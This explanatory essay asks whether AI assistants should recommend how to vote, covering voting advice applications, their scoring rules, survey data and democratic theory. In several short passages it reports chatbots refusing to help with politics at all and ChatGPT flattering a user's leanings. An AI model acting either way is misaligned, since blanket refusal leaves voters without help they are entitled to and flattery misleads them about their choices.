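# Should AI assistants recommend how to vote? Competing democratic ideals and the evidence

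## How voting advice works, from questionnaires to chatbots

Voting advice is help in deciding which party or candidate to support at an election. For more than three decades, voters have got some of it from voting advice applications (VAAs). These websites and apps, and in the early days booklets, compare a user's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates and show how well each fits. Voters now also ask AI assistants, which are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting likely continuations from patterns in a very large body of training text. Both tools can end up naming a party, but they produce that answer in quite different ways, and much of the dispute over whether assistants should give voting advice at all stems from that difference.

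### Five replies to the same question

A voter who asks an assistant "who should I vote for?" may get any of five kinds of reply. The most cautious gives only information, such as the races on the ballot, the rules for registering and links to party programmes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, at first gave a Los Angeles voter named Taylor this kind of reply, linking to voter guides and describing each race. A comparison goes further by setting the candidates side by side on the same points, without choosing among them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that Lisa Veldran, a retired city council staffer in Wisconsin, asked Google's Gemini for a table of the two candidates she was weighing in the primary for governor.

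A ranked match lists the parties or candidates by how well they fit the voter's views, usually with a score for each. VAAs produce ranked matches, and an assistant can imitate them. A conditional recommendation names the one party or candidate that best fits what the voter has said. Taylor eventually got one from Claude. She wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who briefly looked likely to finish in the top two in the open mayoral primary, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. In an unconditional recommendation, the assistant names a party or candidate without knowing anything about the voter's views.

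These categories overlap. Many users will read the top party in a ranked list as a recommendation, whatever the publisher calls it. Unlike a bare recommendation, though, the list shows whether the second party trails by one point or by thirty. The line between conditional and unconditional advice depends on how much the voter has told the assistant. When Marie Erikson tested chatbots for *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* (Erikson, 2026), they often asked about her views before advising her, but they also suggested candidates to watch when she had told them very little. Taylor's case is hard to classify for a different reason. Her condition was a tactical goal, so the advice depended on a forecast of the race as well as on the candidates' positions, and no policy questionnaire would have produced it.

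Withholding means declining to name a party or candidate as the one to choose, whether or not the assistant still gives information. An assistant withholds if it only compares the candidates, and also if it refuses to help at all. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia whom NPR interviewed, had experienced both. ChatGPT had earlier told him it could not help with politics. In September 2026 it said it should not tell him how to vote, then went through the candidates with him for hours, on criteria he chose. Companies' rules and assistants' conduct vary on whether to compare candidates or refuse to help, so anyone who asks whether assistants "refuse" to give voting advice has to say whether they mean declining to recommend a choice or declining to help at all.

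### From a Dutch booklet to Wahl-O-Mat

Tools that rank parties by how closely they match a voter's views are much older than chatbots. StemWijzer, the Dutch application that most later VAAs resemble, started as a booklet for use in schools. Readers went through 60 quotations from election platforms and used a scoring table to work out which party they had most in common with, according to *About the StemWijzer* by ProDemos, the Dutch civic education institute behind the tool. ProDemos dates the booklet to 1989, but Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, whose researchers have long surveyed users of the German equivalent, dates it to 1985. The province of South Holland issued a version on floppy disk for its 1991 elections, and the first online edition followed in 1998.

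That first online edition had 6,500 users. By 2023, StemWijzer had over 9 million, according to *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that VAAs had appeared in 43 countries by 2016 and in more than 80 by September 2025.

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat has run since 2002. Its publisher is the Federal Agency for Civic Education (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, or bpb), a public body legally required to be neutral between political parties. The first edition had 27 statements and covered only parties that already sat in parliament or polled above three percent, according to bpb's *Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*. Since 2009, every party on the ballot has been able to take part, and every edition has had 38 statements. Voters used Wahl-O-Mat around 26 million times before the 2025 federal election, Garzia and colleagues report.

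Young people write the statements. For the 2025 edition, about 20 voters aged 18 to 26 read the manifestos and what the parties had told the media, then drafted 80 to 100 statements with help from academics, statisticians and education specialists (deutschland.de, *Bundestag election*, 2025). A typical statement from the 2024 European edition, in translation, is "The EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes" (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024). The editors look for statements that are clear, relevant and balanced between the parties, then send the long list to the parties.

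Each party itself answers agree, neutral or disagree to every statement and adds a short justification. Its executive or managing director must authorise the answers before they go into the tool. All 29 parties with a list in at least one federal state did this in 2025. The editors then cut the statements to the final 38, using a statistical procedure to remove those on which the parties differ too little. A statement that every party supports cannot help anyone choose, however important it is, so Wahl-O-Mat leaves it out. A score of 70% therefore means 70% agreement on a selection of disputed questions, and is a poor measure of how far voter and party agree on politics as a whole.

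The user sees the 38 statements one at a time and clicks agree, neutral or disagree, or skips. After the last one, the user can mark especially important statements, which then count double, and picks the parties to compare. The results list those parties from closest to most distant, with a bar and a percentage for each. The user can then see which statements they and each party disagree on, and read each party's justification. Since 2021, a "Tuning" feature has also let users change an answer or a weight and see how this affects the ranking.

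The bpb denies that Wahl-O-Mat gives voting advice, calling it a source of information that does not tell anyone how to vote. In support, deutschland.de cites a survey in which over 90% of users already had a general idea of their choice. The survey is evidence about why people use the tool, but it doesn't settle whether a ranked list with one party on top is advice. For the minority who arrive undecided, the list may come fairly close to a conditional recommendation.

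### How the score comes out

bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) is the official description of the calculation. A party gets 2 points for a statement if its answer is the same as the user's, 1 point if only one of them is neutral, and 0 if one agrees and the other disagrees. Points double for statements the user has marked, so a party can earn up to 4 on each. Skipped statements count towards neither the party's points nor the maximum. The percentage on the screen is the party's total points divided by the maximum total.

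In the bpb's example, the user skips two of the 38 statements and marks seven to count double, so the maximum score is 36 × 2 + 7 × 2 = 86. The best of four parties gets 54 points, or 62.8%, and the runner-up gets 49, or 57.0%. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf describes the same rule in reverse, with penalty points for disagreement, so the party with the fewest points comes first. Both versions rank the parties in the same order.

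A smaller case shows how much the weighting can do. Take one voter, two parties and four statements.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Points for A | Party B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | agree | 2 | disagree | 0 |
| 2 | disagree | agree | 0 | disagree | 2 |
| 3 | neutral | neutral | 2 | agree | 1 |
| 4 | agree | disagree | 0 | agree | 2 |
| Total, all statements equal | | | 4 of 8 (50%) | | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
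| Total, statement 1 counts double | | | 6 of 10 (60%) | | 5 of 10 (50%) |

With equal weights, Party B leads Party A by 62.5% to 50%. If the voter marks statement 1 as important, A gets 4 points for it instead of 2, B still gets nothing, and the maximum rises to 10. A now leads by 60% to 50%. A change in salience, the importance the voter gives to an issue, has reversed the result even though the voter's opinions and the parties' positions are the same.

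Answering neutral can also produce a different result from skipping a statement. Suppose the voter in the table has no view on statement 3 and skips it instead of answering neutral. The maximum falls to 6, A keeps 2 points (33.3%) and B keeps 4 (66.7%), so B's lead grows from 12.5 points to more than 33. A party that answered neutral to everything would earn at least 1 of every 2 available points, so it could never score below 50% with any voter. This gives the editors a reason to want statements on which parties take distinguishable positions.

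Political scientists write the general rule as a formula for congruence, the closeness of a party's positions to a voter's. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, give it in this form:

$$\text{Congruence}_j = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, |x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here *j* is the party and *i* is one of *K* issues. The voter's position on issue *i* is *x*ᵢ, and party *j*'s position is *z*ᵢⱼ. The bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not whether the party is to the left or right of the voter. The weight *w*ᵢ is the issue's salience to the voter. The rule multiplies each gap by its weight and adds up the results, and the minus sign turns this measure of distance into a measure of closeness. Perfect agreement gives zero, the highest possible score, and every disagreement lowers the score.

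Wahl-O-Mat is the special case where agree is 1, neutral is 0 and disagree is −1, marked statements have a weight of 2 and others a weight of 1, and statements the user skipped are left out. In the example without weighting, Party A then has a congruence of −4 and Party B of −3. Doubling the weight of the first statement leaves A at −4, because it agreed with the voter there, but lowers B to −5. The percentage match is one minus the total weighted distance divided by the largest possible distance, which is twice the sum of the weights. For A with the double weight, that is 1 − 4/10, or 60%, as in the table.

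Other tools use the same formula with different inputs. Atkinson and Saproza work with a German election survey in which people place themselves from 1 to 11 on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate, and rate the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. A three-step gap on immigration then lowers a party's score by 3 points for a voter who rates the issue 1 and by 15 for a voter who rates it 5. The party positions come from a survey of experts, whereas Wahl-O-Mat asks the parties. The Swiss application Smartvote (2026) codes "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. The middle gap is twice as wide as the outer ones, so a voter and a party match less well when they take opposite sides than when they agree but differ in how strongly.

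Someone has to choose these numbers, and the choice matters more than it may seem. *The design effects of voting advice applications* (Louwerse and Rosema, 2014) examined how matches are calculated, arguing that the design of tools with so many users could affect election outcomes. *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested one such choice in the *Kandidattest*, a Danish application that the media outlet Altinget runs with the public broadcaster. The application offers four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", on 29 questions. It puts the same distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" as between "agree" and a hidden neutral point, but nobody knows whether voters see the distances that way.

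A voter might answer "agree" to every question. Candidate A takes the voter's side on every question but answers "strongly agree" to three of them. Candidate B gives the same answers as the voter except for "disagree" on two questions. If the answer options are equally spaced, A is 3 steps from the voter and B is 4, so A is the better match. Doubling the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" puts A 6 steps away and leaves B at 4, so B becomes the better match. This change generally helps moderates.

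Knudsen and colleagues tested this doubling on 10,000 simulated voters and found that it changed the top candidate for 37.7% of them and the top party for 21.9%. Altinget keeps no data on its users, so the simulated voters are candidates' own answers with some noise added, and candidates' opinions may well be more consistent than the public's. The figures also include cases in which a tie for first place only gained or lost a candidate or party. But even if the true figures were half as large, a technical decision that voters don't see would change the top match for many people.

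### What an assistant does differently

So a published rule doesn't guarantee neutral advice, but it lets outsiders find the problem. Altinget had described its method and handed over the candidates' answers, so a university team could rerun the matching with one number changed. A voter could likewise check a Wahl-O-Mat result by hand.

An assistant has no such rule to rerun. Atkinson and Saproza think that language models do something like matching, since they tend to reason from the voter's preferences and priorities. But the output is probabilistic, and no one can say with certainty why a particular voter got a particular party. Developers also shape a model's behaviour in training, and Atkinson and Saproza think the effect on party recommendations is almost impossible to trace. An assistant will readily write out reasons for its suggestion. They may be good reasons, and the voter can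 argue with them, but they are not a calculation that someone else could repeat to get the same answer. Researchers therefore have to test assistants from outside, by entering many voter profiles and examining the responses.

An assistant also has no fixed list of statements, so voters can raise any issue they care about. In a VAA the editors choose the 30 or 40 questions, and a voter whose main concern is missing cannot add it. Johnson told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, but votes for a Democrat or a third party when the Republican candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration and refugees. Those views would be hard to express by choosing agree, neutral or disagree. However, two voters with the same opinions may mention different things to an assistant, or mention them in a different order, and get different advice, whereas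 a questionnaire would treat them alike.

Wahl-O-Mat gets its party positions from the parties, which sign off on them. An AI assistant relies on a web search or on its training data, which stop at some date and may miss what the parties promised during the campaign. When it finds little about a position, it has to leave a gap or guess. Leaving a gap is better, as ChatGPT did in Johnson's conversation when it found little on immigration from one Senate candidate, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and avoided crediting her with standard Democratic positions without evidence. An assistant can also cover a county commission race even if no one has built a questionnaire for it, and some of the voters NPR spoke to use chatbots mainly for such local contests. But Erikson points out that models have the least information about these contests.

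Unlike a questionnaire, a chatbot responds to the person as well as to the answers. Johnson described ChatGPT as "a people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever he leans towards. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher whom NPR consulted, worries that voters will leave more confident without having learned much. Wahl-O-Mat cannot flatter users, but it also cannot explain a statement in simpler words when they are stuck. Some developers have tried to combine the two approaches by putting a chatbot inside a VAA to explain the statements, while still using the published rule for matching.

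For these reasons, experiments that give an assistant a voter's answers in a set format have to be read with some caution. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini the positions and priorities of 6,022 German voters on three issues and required it to pick a party. This made the assistant comparable with a VAA, as intended, but it also removed most of what makes a real conversation different from using a VAA.

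### How many voters use them

VAAs are widely used in much of Europe. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) draws on national surveys from 48 elections in 15 democracies. In elections since 2020, the share of respondents who said they had used a VAA ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023. Use tends to be higher where there are more parties to choose from, and it has grown in nearly every country studied. These survey figures are a better guide than the visit counts that publishers announce, because many people fill in the same questionnaire several times. But they probably still overstate how common VAA use is, because election surveys tend to ask about VAAs only once they have become popular.

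VAA users tend to be younger, better educated and more interested in politics than the electorate as a whole, so the people who could use the most help with party positions are the least likely to use one. A 60-year-old is about 20 percentage points less likely to use a VAA than a 30-year-old, and someone with only primary education is about 20 points less likely than a graduate. Interest in politics raises the likelihood by about 15 points.

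AI assistants are less widely used for voting advice than questionnaires are. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Eight percent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Of these, 76% had looked up where candidates stand on the issues and 40% wanted suggestions on how to make their vote choices. This second group, about 3% of all adults (40% of 8%), is the most relevant to whether assistants should recommend how to vote.

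British figures are a little higher. *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) reports that 4.5% of 2,137 UK adults surveyed had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for, while 14.1% were open to doing so in future. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7% of respondents surveyed in the week before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026 had used a chatbot to help them decide. Among those aged 16 to 24, the figure was 13%.

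In the Netherlands, where voters commonly use StemWijzer, AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports a survey of 1,220 people before the October 2025 election. One in ten said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice, and 77% said they were unlikely to. The paper extrapolates this to 1.8 million citizens, which seems too high because it is a tenth of the whole population, including children. The Dutch figure is also not directly comparable with the British and American ones, because the question was about intentions and covered advice on election issues as well as on parties and candidates.

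Even 3% of American adults is several million people, and in a close race a few percent of voters can exceed the margin. It is less clear whether assistants will reach the voters whom VAAs miss. Atkinson and Saproza expect them to, because chatbots are built into apps that people open every day and need no questionnaire. Surveys so far mostly show more use among younger people, as with VAAs. Among Americans under 50, 11% use chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those who are older. The Dutch and Scottish figures show a similar tendency, although Yousefi and colleagues found no significant difference by age in political use. None of these figures is broken down by voters' interest in politics, which would settle the question.

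Which of the five replies an assistant should give depends on what one thinks elections are for, and there are three main views. On the aggregative view, elections exist to combine citizens' existing preferences accurately and fairly, so a tool that matches voters to the parties closest to them serves democracy. On the deliberative view, votes have authority when they rest on preferences citizens formed by weighing reasons and other people's perspectives, so an assistant should help with that weighing before it recommends a party or candidate. On the autonomy-based view, a vote should express the citizen's own judgement, free from undue influence, so an assistant should leave the choice of party or candidate to the voter.

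## The case for recommending a party that fits the voter's preferences

On the aggregative view, a vote gives a citizen's wishes their fair share of power only if it goes to a party that shares those wishes. Finding that party takes time, and a single vote is almost never worth that time. Many people therefore vote for parties they disagree with, and the less informed do so more often. An assistant that accurately named the party closest to a voter's stated views would correct this error with very little effort from the voter. If the assistant refuses, the error remains, mostly among the people who know least about politics.

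Anderson and Fossen point out in *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory* that VAAs already rest on this reasoning. According to *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence*, a competent voter on this account must know how far they agree with each party on each issue and combine those agreements into one overall judgement. A matching tool does both for the voter. The argument takes the voter's preferences as given, which deliberative theorists reject, but its other steps can be examined without settling that dispute.

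### The cost of knowing where parties stand

An economist, Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, gave the classic explanation of why voters know so little. Learning about the parties benefits a voter only if it changes their vote and that vote then decides the election. Write *B* for what it is worth to the voter to have the right party win, *p* for the probability that one vote decides the result, and *c* for the cost of finding out which party is right. Learning pays only if

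$$p \times B > c$$

Suppose the right government would be worth €5,000 to a voter whose chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million. The expected benefit of choosing the right party is then half a cent, which isn't worth even a few minutes spent reading a manifesto. Downs concluded that for most citizens political ignorance is a rational response to their situation rather than a sign of apathy, and political scientists call it rational ignorance.

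Everyone would gain if most voters were well informed, because parties would then have to serve them. But each voter gets that benefit whether or not they learn anything themselves, so each leaves the learning to others. Downs concludes in his book of the same year that the election "does not reflect the true consent of the governed" (quoted by the blogger DBx, 2017).

Ignorance also makes political influence unequal. Downs reasoned that if everyone knew everything, a government would give each citizen's preferences the same weight, since each has one vote. But when information takes time or money to get, persuaders can sway uncertain voters by supplying only the facts that favour their own side. People with the money to do this influence many more votes than they cast. If an assistant withholds a recommendation, the voter still relies on other people's advice, and the next source may well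 be a campaign advertisement.

Millions of people spend ten minutes on Wahl-O-Mat, though that time is also worth more than half a cent, so the inequality, taken literally, underestimates how much information voters will seek. Downs recognized that people may enjoy being informed, expect a close result, or want to influence other voters or the government. He also noted that everyone picks up some information without trying, from small talk or the car radio. Learning party positions from an assistant that people already use for recipes and tax questions takes only a little more effort.

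The next step in the argument is that ignorance leads to mismatched votes. Atkinson and Saproza cite five studies, one of them a comparison of 30 countries, in which less informed voters agreed less with the party they supported. This is good evidence of a pattern, but not every mismatch is a mistake. Someone who knows little about policy may also care little about it, and vote out of loyalty or because they like the leader. By the aggregative standard, the only voters who lose out are those who would have chosen differently had they known the parties' positions. It is hard to say how many such voters there are, but someone who asks an assistant which party fits their views is probably one of them. Well-informed voters can do without the answer, so a general refusal hurts poorly informed voters most. Atkinson and Saproza's test of Gemini also suggests this.

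### Voting well without knowing much

According to the literature on shortcuts, people can often choose well on a complicated question if they know where someone with a clear stake in it stands. A voter who follows a recommendation without learning the facts behind it may therefore not be voting in ignorance.

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, tested this on five rival insurance reform measures that Californians voted on in 1988. The measures were complicated, and none was clearly tied to a major party. Trial lawyers sponsored Proposition 100, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sponsored Proposition 103, and the insurance industry sponsored Propositions 104 and 106 (Los Angeles Times, *The Times Poll: Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*). Lupia surveyed voters to find out whether they knew what the measures would do and where the insurance industry stood on each.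 He then compared well-informed voters who knew the industry's position with two groups of poorly informed voters, those who knew it and those who did not.

In Lupia's data, poorly informed voters who knew where the industry stood voted much like well-informed voters. Their support for each of the five measures was within 2.5 percentage points of the well-informed group's. Among voters who knew neither the facts nor the industry's position, support differed from that group's by about 8 to 49 points. The widest gap was on Proposition 103, the only one of the five to pass, which won 51.1% of the vote according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Election Returns*.

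The match partly reflects how Lupia scored knowledge. Respondents got credit for boxes they left blank, so a lucky guesser could count as well informed. If we count only the boxes people ticked and deduct a point for each wrong tick, poorly informed voters with the shortcut end up 3 to 8 points from the well informed, while those without it are 11 to 36 points away. The shortcut still helps a great deal, but it no longer closes almost all of the gap.

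A more serious difficulty is that Lupia measured only whether people voted as well-informed voters do, not whether they voted for what they wanted. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins measured both in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. They interviewed 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted like those who knew the basic facts about it, much as Lupia would have predicted. But neither group voted more consistently with their own stated views on renewable energy than people who knew nothing. Most people voted in line with their views whatever they knew.

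That probably doesn't hold for elections generally; if it did, an assistant would have little to correct. A single question about renewable energy is a crude test, since a person can favour renewable energy and still think Proposition 7 is a bad law. Burnett and colleagues also contrast their result with Larry Bartels's work on presidential elections, which found that less informed voters more often voted against their own policy preferences. Voters can read what a ballot measure would do, but they have to find out what a candidate would do.

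Shortcuts also work only under certain conditions. Lupia (1991) showed in his doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, that without credible signals from others, rational voters can end up voting for the outcome they like least, and that wealthy interests can exploit this. Californians could use the insurers' position because they knew what insurers wanted. An assistant's recommendation has no such obvious interest behind it, so voters can rely on it only if they have reason to think it follows from their answers and the parties' real positions.

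Party labels are shortcuts too. Downs thought that voters save effort by comparing parties' general ideologies instead of their policies one by one. An assistant adds little if labels work well enough, but Atkinson and Saproza think they work less well than they used to, because the ties between social groups and particular parties have loosened. A recommendation is probably most useful where voters learn least from party labels, as in a nonpartisan local race or on a German ballot with more than twenty parties. It is less useful to an American who already knows which party they prefer and is choosing between a Republican and a Democrat for the Senate.

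### Why the voter's views have to come first

All of this supports only recommendations that are conditional on the voter's preferences. The congruence formula requires the voter's positions and the weight of each issue. If an assistant names a party without these inputs, it is basing the recommendation on something other than the voter's preferences.

An unconditional recommendation can distort the vote even when it is the best guess about each user. Suppose 40% of an assistant's undecided users are closest to Party A, 35% to Party B and 25% to Party C. If the assistant knows nothing about the individual user, it will be right most often by recommending A every time. But if all the users follow that advice, A gets 100% of their votes instead of 40%, and B and C get none. Had the same people picked a party at random, each party would have received about a third, which is much closer to what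 they wanted, because individual mistakes partly cancel out when they don't all favor the same party. And if the recommendation comes from the developer's own politics, one company's preference decides the vote of every user who follows it, creating a larger version of the inequality that worried Downs.

The same reasoning counts against advice based on very little information. If a voter has mentioned only high rents, any party the assistant names will depend mostly on what it assumes about the voter's other views. On the aggregative view, the assistant should ask more questions first or present the answer as a match on housing alone.

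### Choosing a person rather than a programme

Matching by policy assumes that representatives are delegates, who carry out their voters' wishes. Others see representatives as trustees, who use their own judgement about the common good and may depart from what their voters want. Ladner and Tabin (2015), in *VAAs and Issue‐Voting*, trace the case for trustees to Edmund Burke and John Stuart Mill, who thought that members bound to fixed positions could not really debate in parliament. A voter looking for a trustee needs to know whether a candidate is competent and honest, and Anderson and Fossen note that VAAs typically leave this out. Downs gives another reason to look beyond positions. In his model, voters judge parties mainly by what happened in the term just ending, because that judgement rests on facts rather than on conjecture about promises.

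Even people who like matching tools care about more than policy. Ladner and Tabin surveyed about 800 Smartvote users around the 2015 cantonal election in Zurich. Some 92% said that candidates' positions on Smartvote were important or rather important to their choice, 64% said the same of competence, and about half said the same of personality. The respondents were volunteers, and Ladner and Tabin expected them to be unusually keen on matching by issues, so the wider electorate may well give policy less weight.

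The aggregative view can accommodate much of this. A wish for an experienced or honest representative is also a preference, and a voter can tell an assistant about it, which no list of 38 policy statements allows. Positions also help voters choose a trustee, because they indicate something about a candidate's values, and a representative who shares the voter's values needs less watching. But while an assistant can look up a party's stated position on a tax, it can only rate a candidate's integrity by relying on press coverage that may be thin or hostile. A policy match is therefore a reasonable basis for a recommendation where people vote for party lists, but a much weaker one for a mayor, whose work consists largely of decisions that nobody foresaw during the campaign.

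### When the closest party is the wrong vote

Voters who care about the outcome sometimes have good reason not to vote for the party they like best. Suppose the candidate with the most votes wins, and a voter values a victory for Candidate A, the best match, at 10 points, for B at 7 and for C at 0. A is far behind, so one more vote has a one in a million chance of breaking a tie between B and C, but only a one in 100 million chance of breaking a tie between A and either rival. A vote for A then has an expected value of 10/100 million from a possible tie with C plus 3/100 million from one with B, or 0.13 millionths of a point. A vote for B is worth almost 7 millionths, over fifty times as much.

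The problem also arises in proportional systems, where a small party may fall short of the threshold for winning seats, and a party that gets in usually has to share power. Downs observed that multiparty systems seem to offer voters a choice between clear programmes, but that governments rarely follow just one of them. A coalition takes some policies from each member. A voter might therefore get more of what they want by strengthening their second choice inside a coalition than by voting for a first choice that will sit in opposition.

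This is a sound objection to always naming the closest party, as VAAs do. It has less force against conditional recommendations in general, because an assistant can consider the voter's goal and the state of the race, as Claude did for the Los Angeles voter who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt out. But such advice depends on an accurate forecast. Many local races have no polls, and an assistant that tells a million people that A cannot win helps to make it true. Tactical voting is also a problem on the aggregative view itself, because a tactical vote for B hides support for A. It seems best for the assistant to name the closest party and the tactical choice separately, and to give the forecast behind the tactical choice, so that the voter can decide whether to compromise.

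### Which party counts as closest

The matching rule in most VAAs is a proximity model, in which a voter prefers the party whose position is nearest. Directional models start from a different idea of what voters want. They treat an issue as having two sides, and voters prefer parties that take their side and push hard for it. In the simplest version, one measures the voter's position *x* and the party's position *z* from the neutral point *n*, multiplies the two, and adds up the results over the issues, weighted as before:

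$$\text{Directional score}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, (x_i - n)(z_{ij} - n)$$

On the 1-to-11 immigration scale, 6 is neutral and 11 means the tightest restrictions. If a voter is at 7, Party A at 5 and Party B at 11, A wins under the proximity rule because it is two steps from the voter and B is four. Under the directional rule, A scores 1 × −1 = −1 and B scores 1 × 5 = 5, so B wins. The choice of rule therefore determines whether a voter who mildly favours restriction is matched with a party that mildly opposes it or with the most restrictive party. Some VAAs combine the two rules.

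Discounting models produce a similar effect for a different reason. Suppose current policy is at 3, the voter wants 7, and any party in office will achieve only half the change it promises. A party that promises 7 delivers 5, while one that promises 11 delivers 7, so the more extreme party gives the moderate voter the policy they want. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may have used directional or discounting logic in some cases where it departed from a proximity model.

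Which issues are included matters even more. In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) used Smartvote data from the 2019 and 2023 Swiss elections to test how far someone with a partisan aim could shift the results. Picking the questions most favourable to a party could increase its share of the top recommendations by up to 261%, compared with up to 105% for changing the matching method and about 15% for changing the available weights.

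Someone who holds the aggregative view could reply that many of these reversals matter little to the voter, because the two parties are almost equally close. Even the best match is usually rough. In *The representative deficit in different European Party Systems*, Bright, Garzia and colleagues (2016) found that the best-matching party left 28% of the average user's preferences unmatched in a VAA for the 2009 European elections, and 32% in its 2014 successor. But this reply doesn't cover the immigration example, where the two rules lead to parties with opposite policies.

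Unlike a questionnaire with a fixed rule, an assistant can ask whether the voter wants a party near their own position or one that will pull policy firmly in their direction. *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* includes respect for the user's own way of comparing parties among its four criteria for voting advice applications (VAAs), and finds that current VAAs fall short of it. An assistant could also compare the parties under several rules. If the same party comes first each time, the assistant can recommend it with some confidence. If not, no party is simply the closest, and an honest assistant would name two and explain how they differ.

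### Parties that answer to attract matches

The inputs to a match can also be unreliable, because parties and candidates know that their answers affect how often a VAA recommends them. Smartvote, for example, squares the gap between voter and candidate on each question before adding up, so one large disagreement counts more than several small ones. If half the voters answer "yes" (100) to a question and half answer "no" (0), a candidate can reduce their average squared gap by giving a moderate answer, even if they hold a firm view.

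| Candidate's answer | Average gap | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (100) | 50 | 5,000 |
| Rather yes (75) | 50 | 3,125 |

Measured by plain distance, the two answers are equally close to the electorate as a whole. When the gaps are squared, "rather yes" is much closer, even though the candidate's opinion hasn't changed. Berdoz and colleagues simulated a party whose candidates all softened their answers in this way while everyone else's stayed the same. In the best case, the party's share of top recommendations rose by 248%. They also used voters' answers to build an artificial candidate that would appeal to as many voters as possible. In almost every canton, it appeared among the top recommendations for more than half the voters. The version for Zurich gave an extreme answer to only 2 of the 75 questions.

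Softening is the more worrying of the two tactics because it requires no data on voters and barely departs from the truth. If every party did it, the advantage would presumably shrink, but voters would learn less about each party from its answers.

Defenders of matching can point out that a published answer is also a promise. Ladner and Tabin argue that precise positions make it easier for voters to check what representatives do in office and to punish those who break their word. This should deter a party from switching sides to attract matches, but it will not deter one from answering "rather yes" when it means "yes", since no later vote in parliament would expose the difference. A scoring rule that does not square the gaps would remove the reward for doing this, at least in the example above. An assistant can also compare parties' answers with their voting records and experts' assessments,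 although a new party has no record to check. Once enough voters ask assistants for a match, parties will have a reason to tailor their websites to the models that read them.

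## The case for helping voters deliberate instead of naming a party

Many voters haven't worked out what they want, but the aggregative case for a recommendation assumes that they have and just don't know which party offers it. Someone might click "agree" on a statement about nuclear power after three seconds' thought but "disagree" after ten minutes', and even a perfect matching rule will then find the party that suits the three-second opinion. The aggregative view treats the problem as voters not knowing the parties' positions (*z*ᵢⱼ in the congruence formula), but on the deliberative view it lies at least as much in the voter's own positions and priorities (*x*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ), which the formula takes as given.

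### What matching tools take for granted

Anderson and Fossen (2014), in *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?*, call the usual design of VAAs the matching model. They argue that it depends on contestable assumptions about how elections should work and what makes a good citizen, and that these assumptions come from the aggregative view. They compare it with a deliberative alternative and an agonistic one. Supporters of the agonistic alternative object that matching teaches voters to accept the existing choice of parties and issues.

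In their chapter of the same year, Anderson and Fossen examine the model's assumptions about voters more closely. Developers want to close what they call a competence gap between how well informed voters are and how well informed they would have to be for elections to work properly. The matching model assumes that the gap consists entirely of not knowing where the parties stand, and it works only if voters already have fairly clear and stable policy preferences.

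Anderson and Fossen cite a lot of research that casts doubt on such preferences. People misjudge probabilities, filter out information that challenges their beliefs, and change their answers when someone frames the issue differently. These errors tend to run in the same direction, so they do not cancel out across a large electorate as random mistakes would. If most voters overestimate the same danger, matching each of them accurately to a party reproduces the mistake in parliament.

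The deliberative objection would hold even if voters made no such errors. Deliberative democrats deny that a preference has authority just because somebody has it. They see politics as a joint attempt to solve public problems, in which people may well change their minds. They think a preference should guide lawmaking only if it is well considered, which in Anderson and Fossen's account includes taking other people's perspectives into account. A competent voter therefore has to examine their preferences in this way before being matched with a party.

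Some VAAs are designed in a way that discourages deliberation. Their developers also use the answers as an opinion poll, and users who reconsider halfway through spoil the data, so the developers have a reason to keep the tool from changing anyone's mind. Anderson and Fossen suggest that this may be a reason not to treat VAAs as measuring instruments. They don't claim that the deliberative view is correct, and they allow that the assumptions behind matching might be justified, but they object that developers rarely argue for those assumptions.

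### Reasons that other people could accept

The theory behind the objection comes largely from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1996), he distinguishes the informal public sphere, where citizens form opinions by talking and reading, from the parliaments and courts that make binding decisions. He argues that laws are legitimate only if those decisions stay open to arguments that people have tested in public. Elections can bring citizens' opinions into parliament whether or not they have been tested in this way.

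Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that citizens also owe each other reasons for the laws they support. A law binds the people who voted against it, so its supporters should give reasons that those people could accept as fair even while disagreeing. A voter who thinks "my rent is too high" would have to look beyond their own situation and argue, for example, that nobody should lose their home because the neighbourhood has become fashionable, which is a reason that a landlord can consider and answer.

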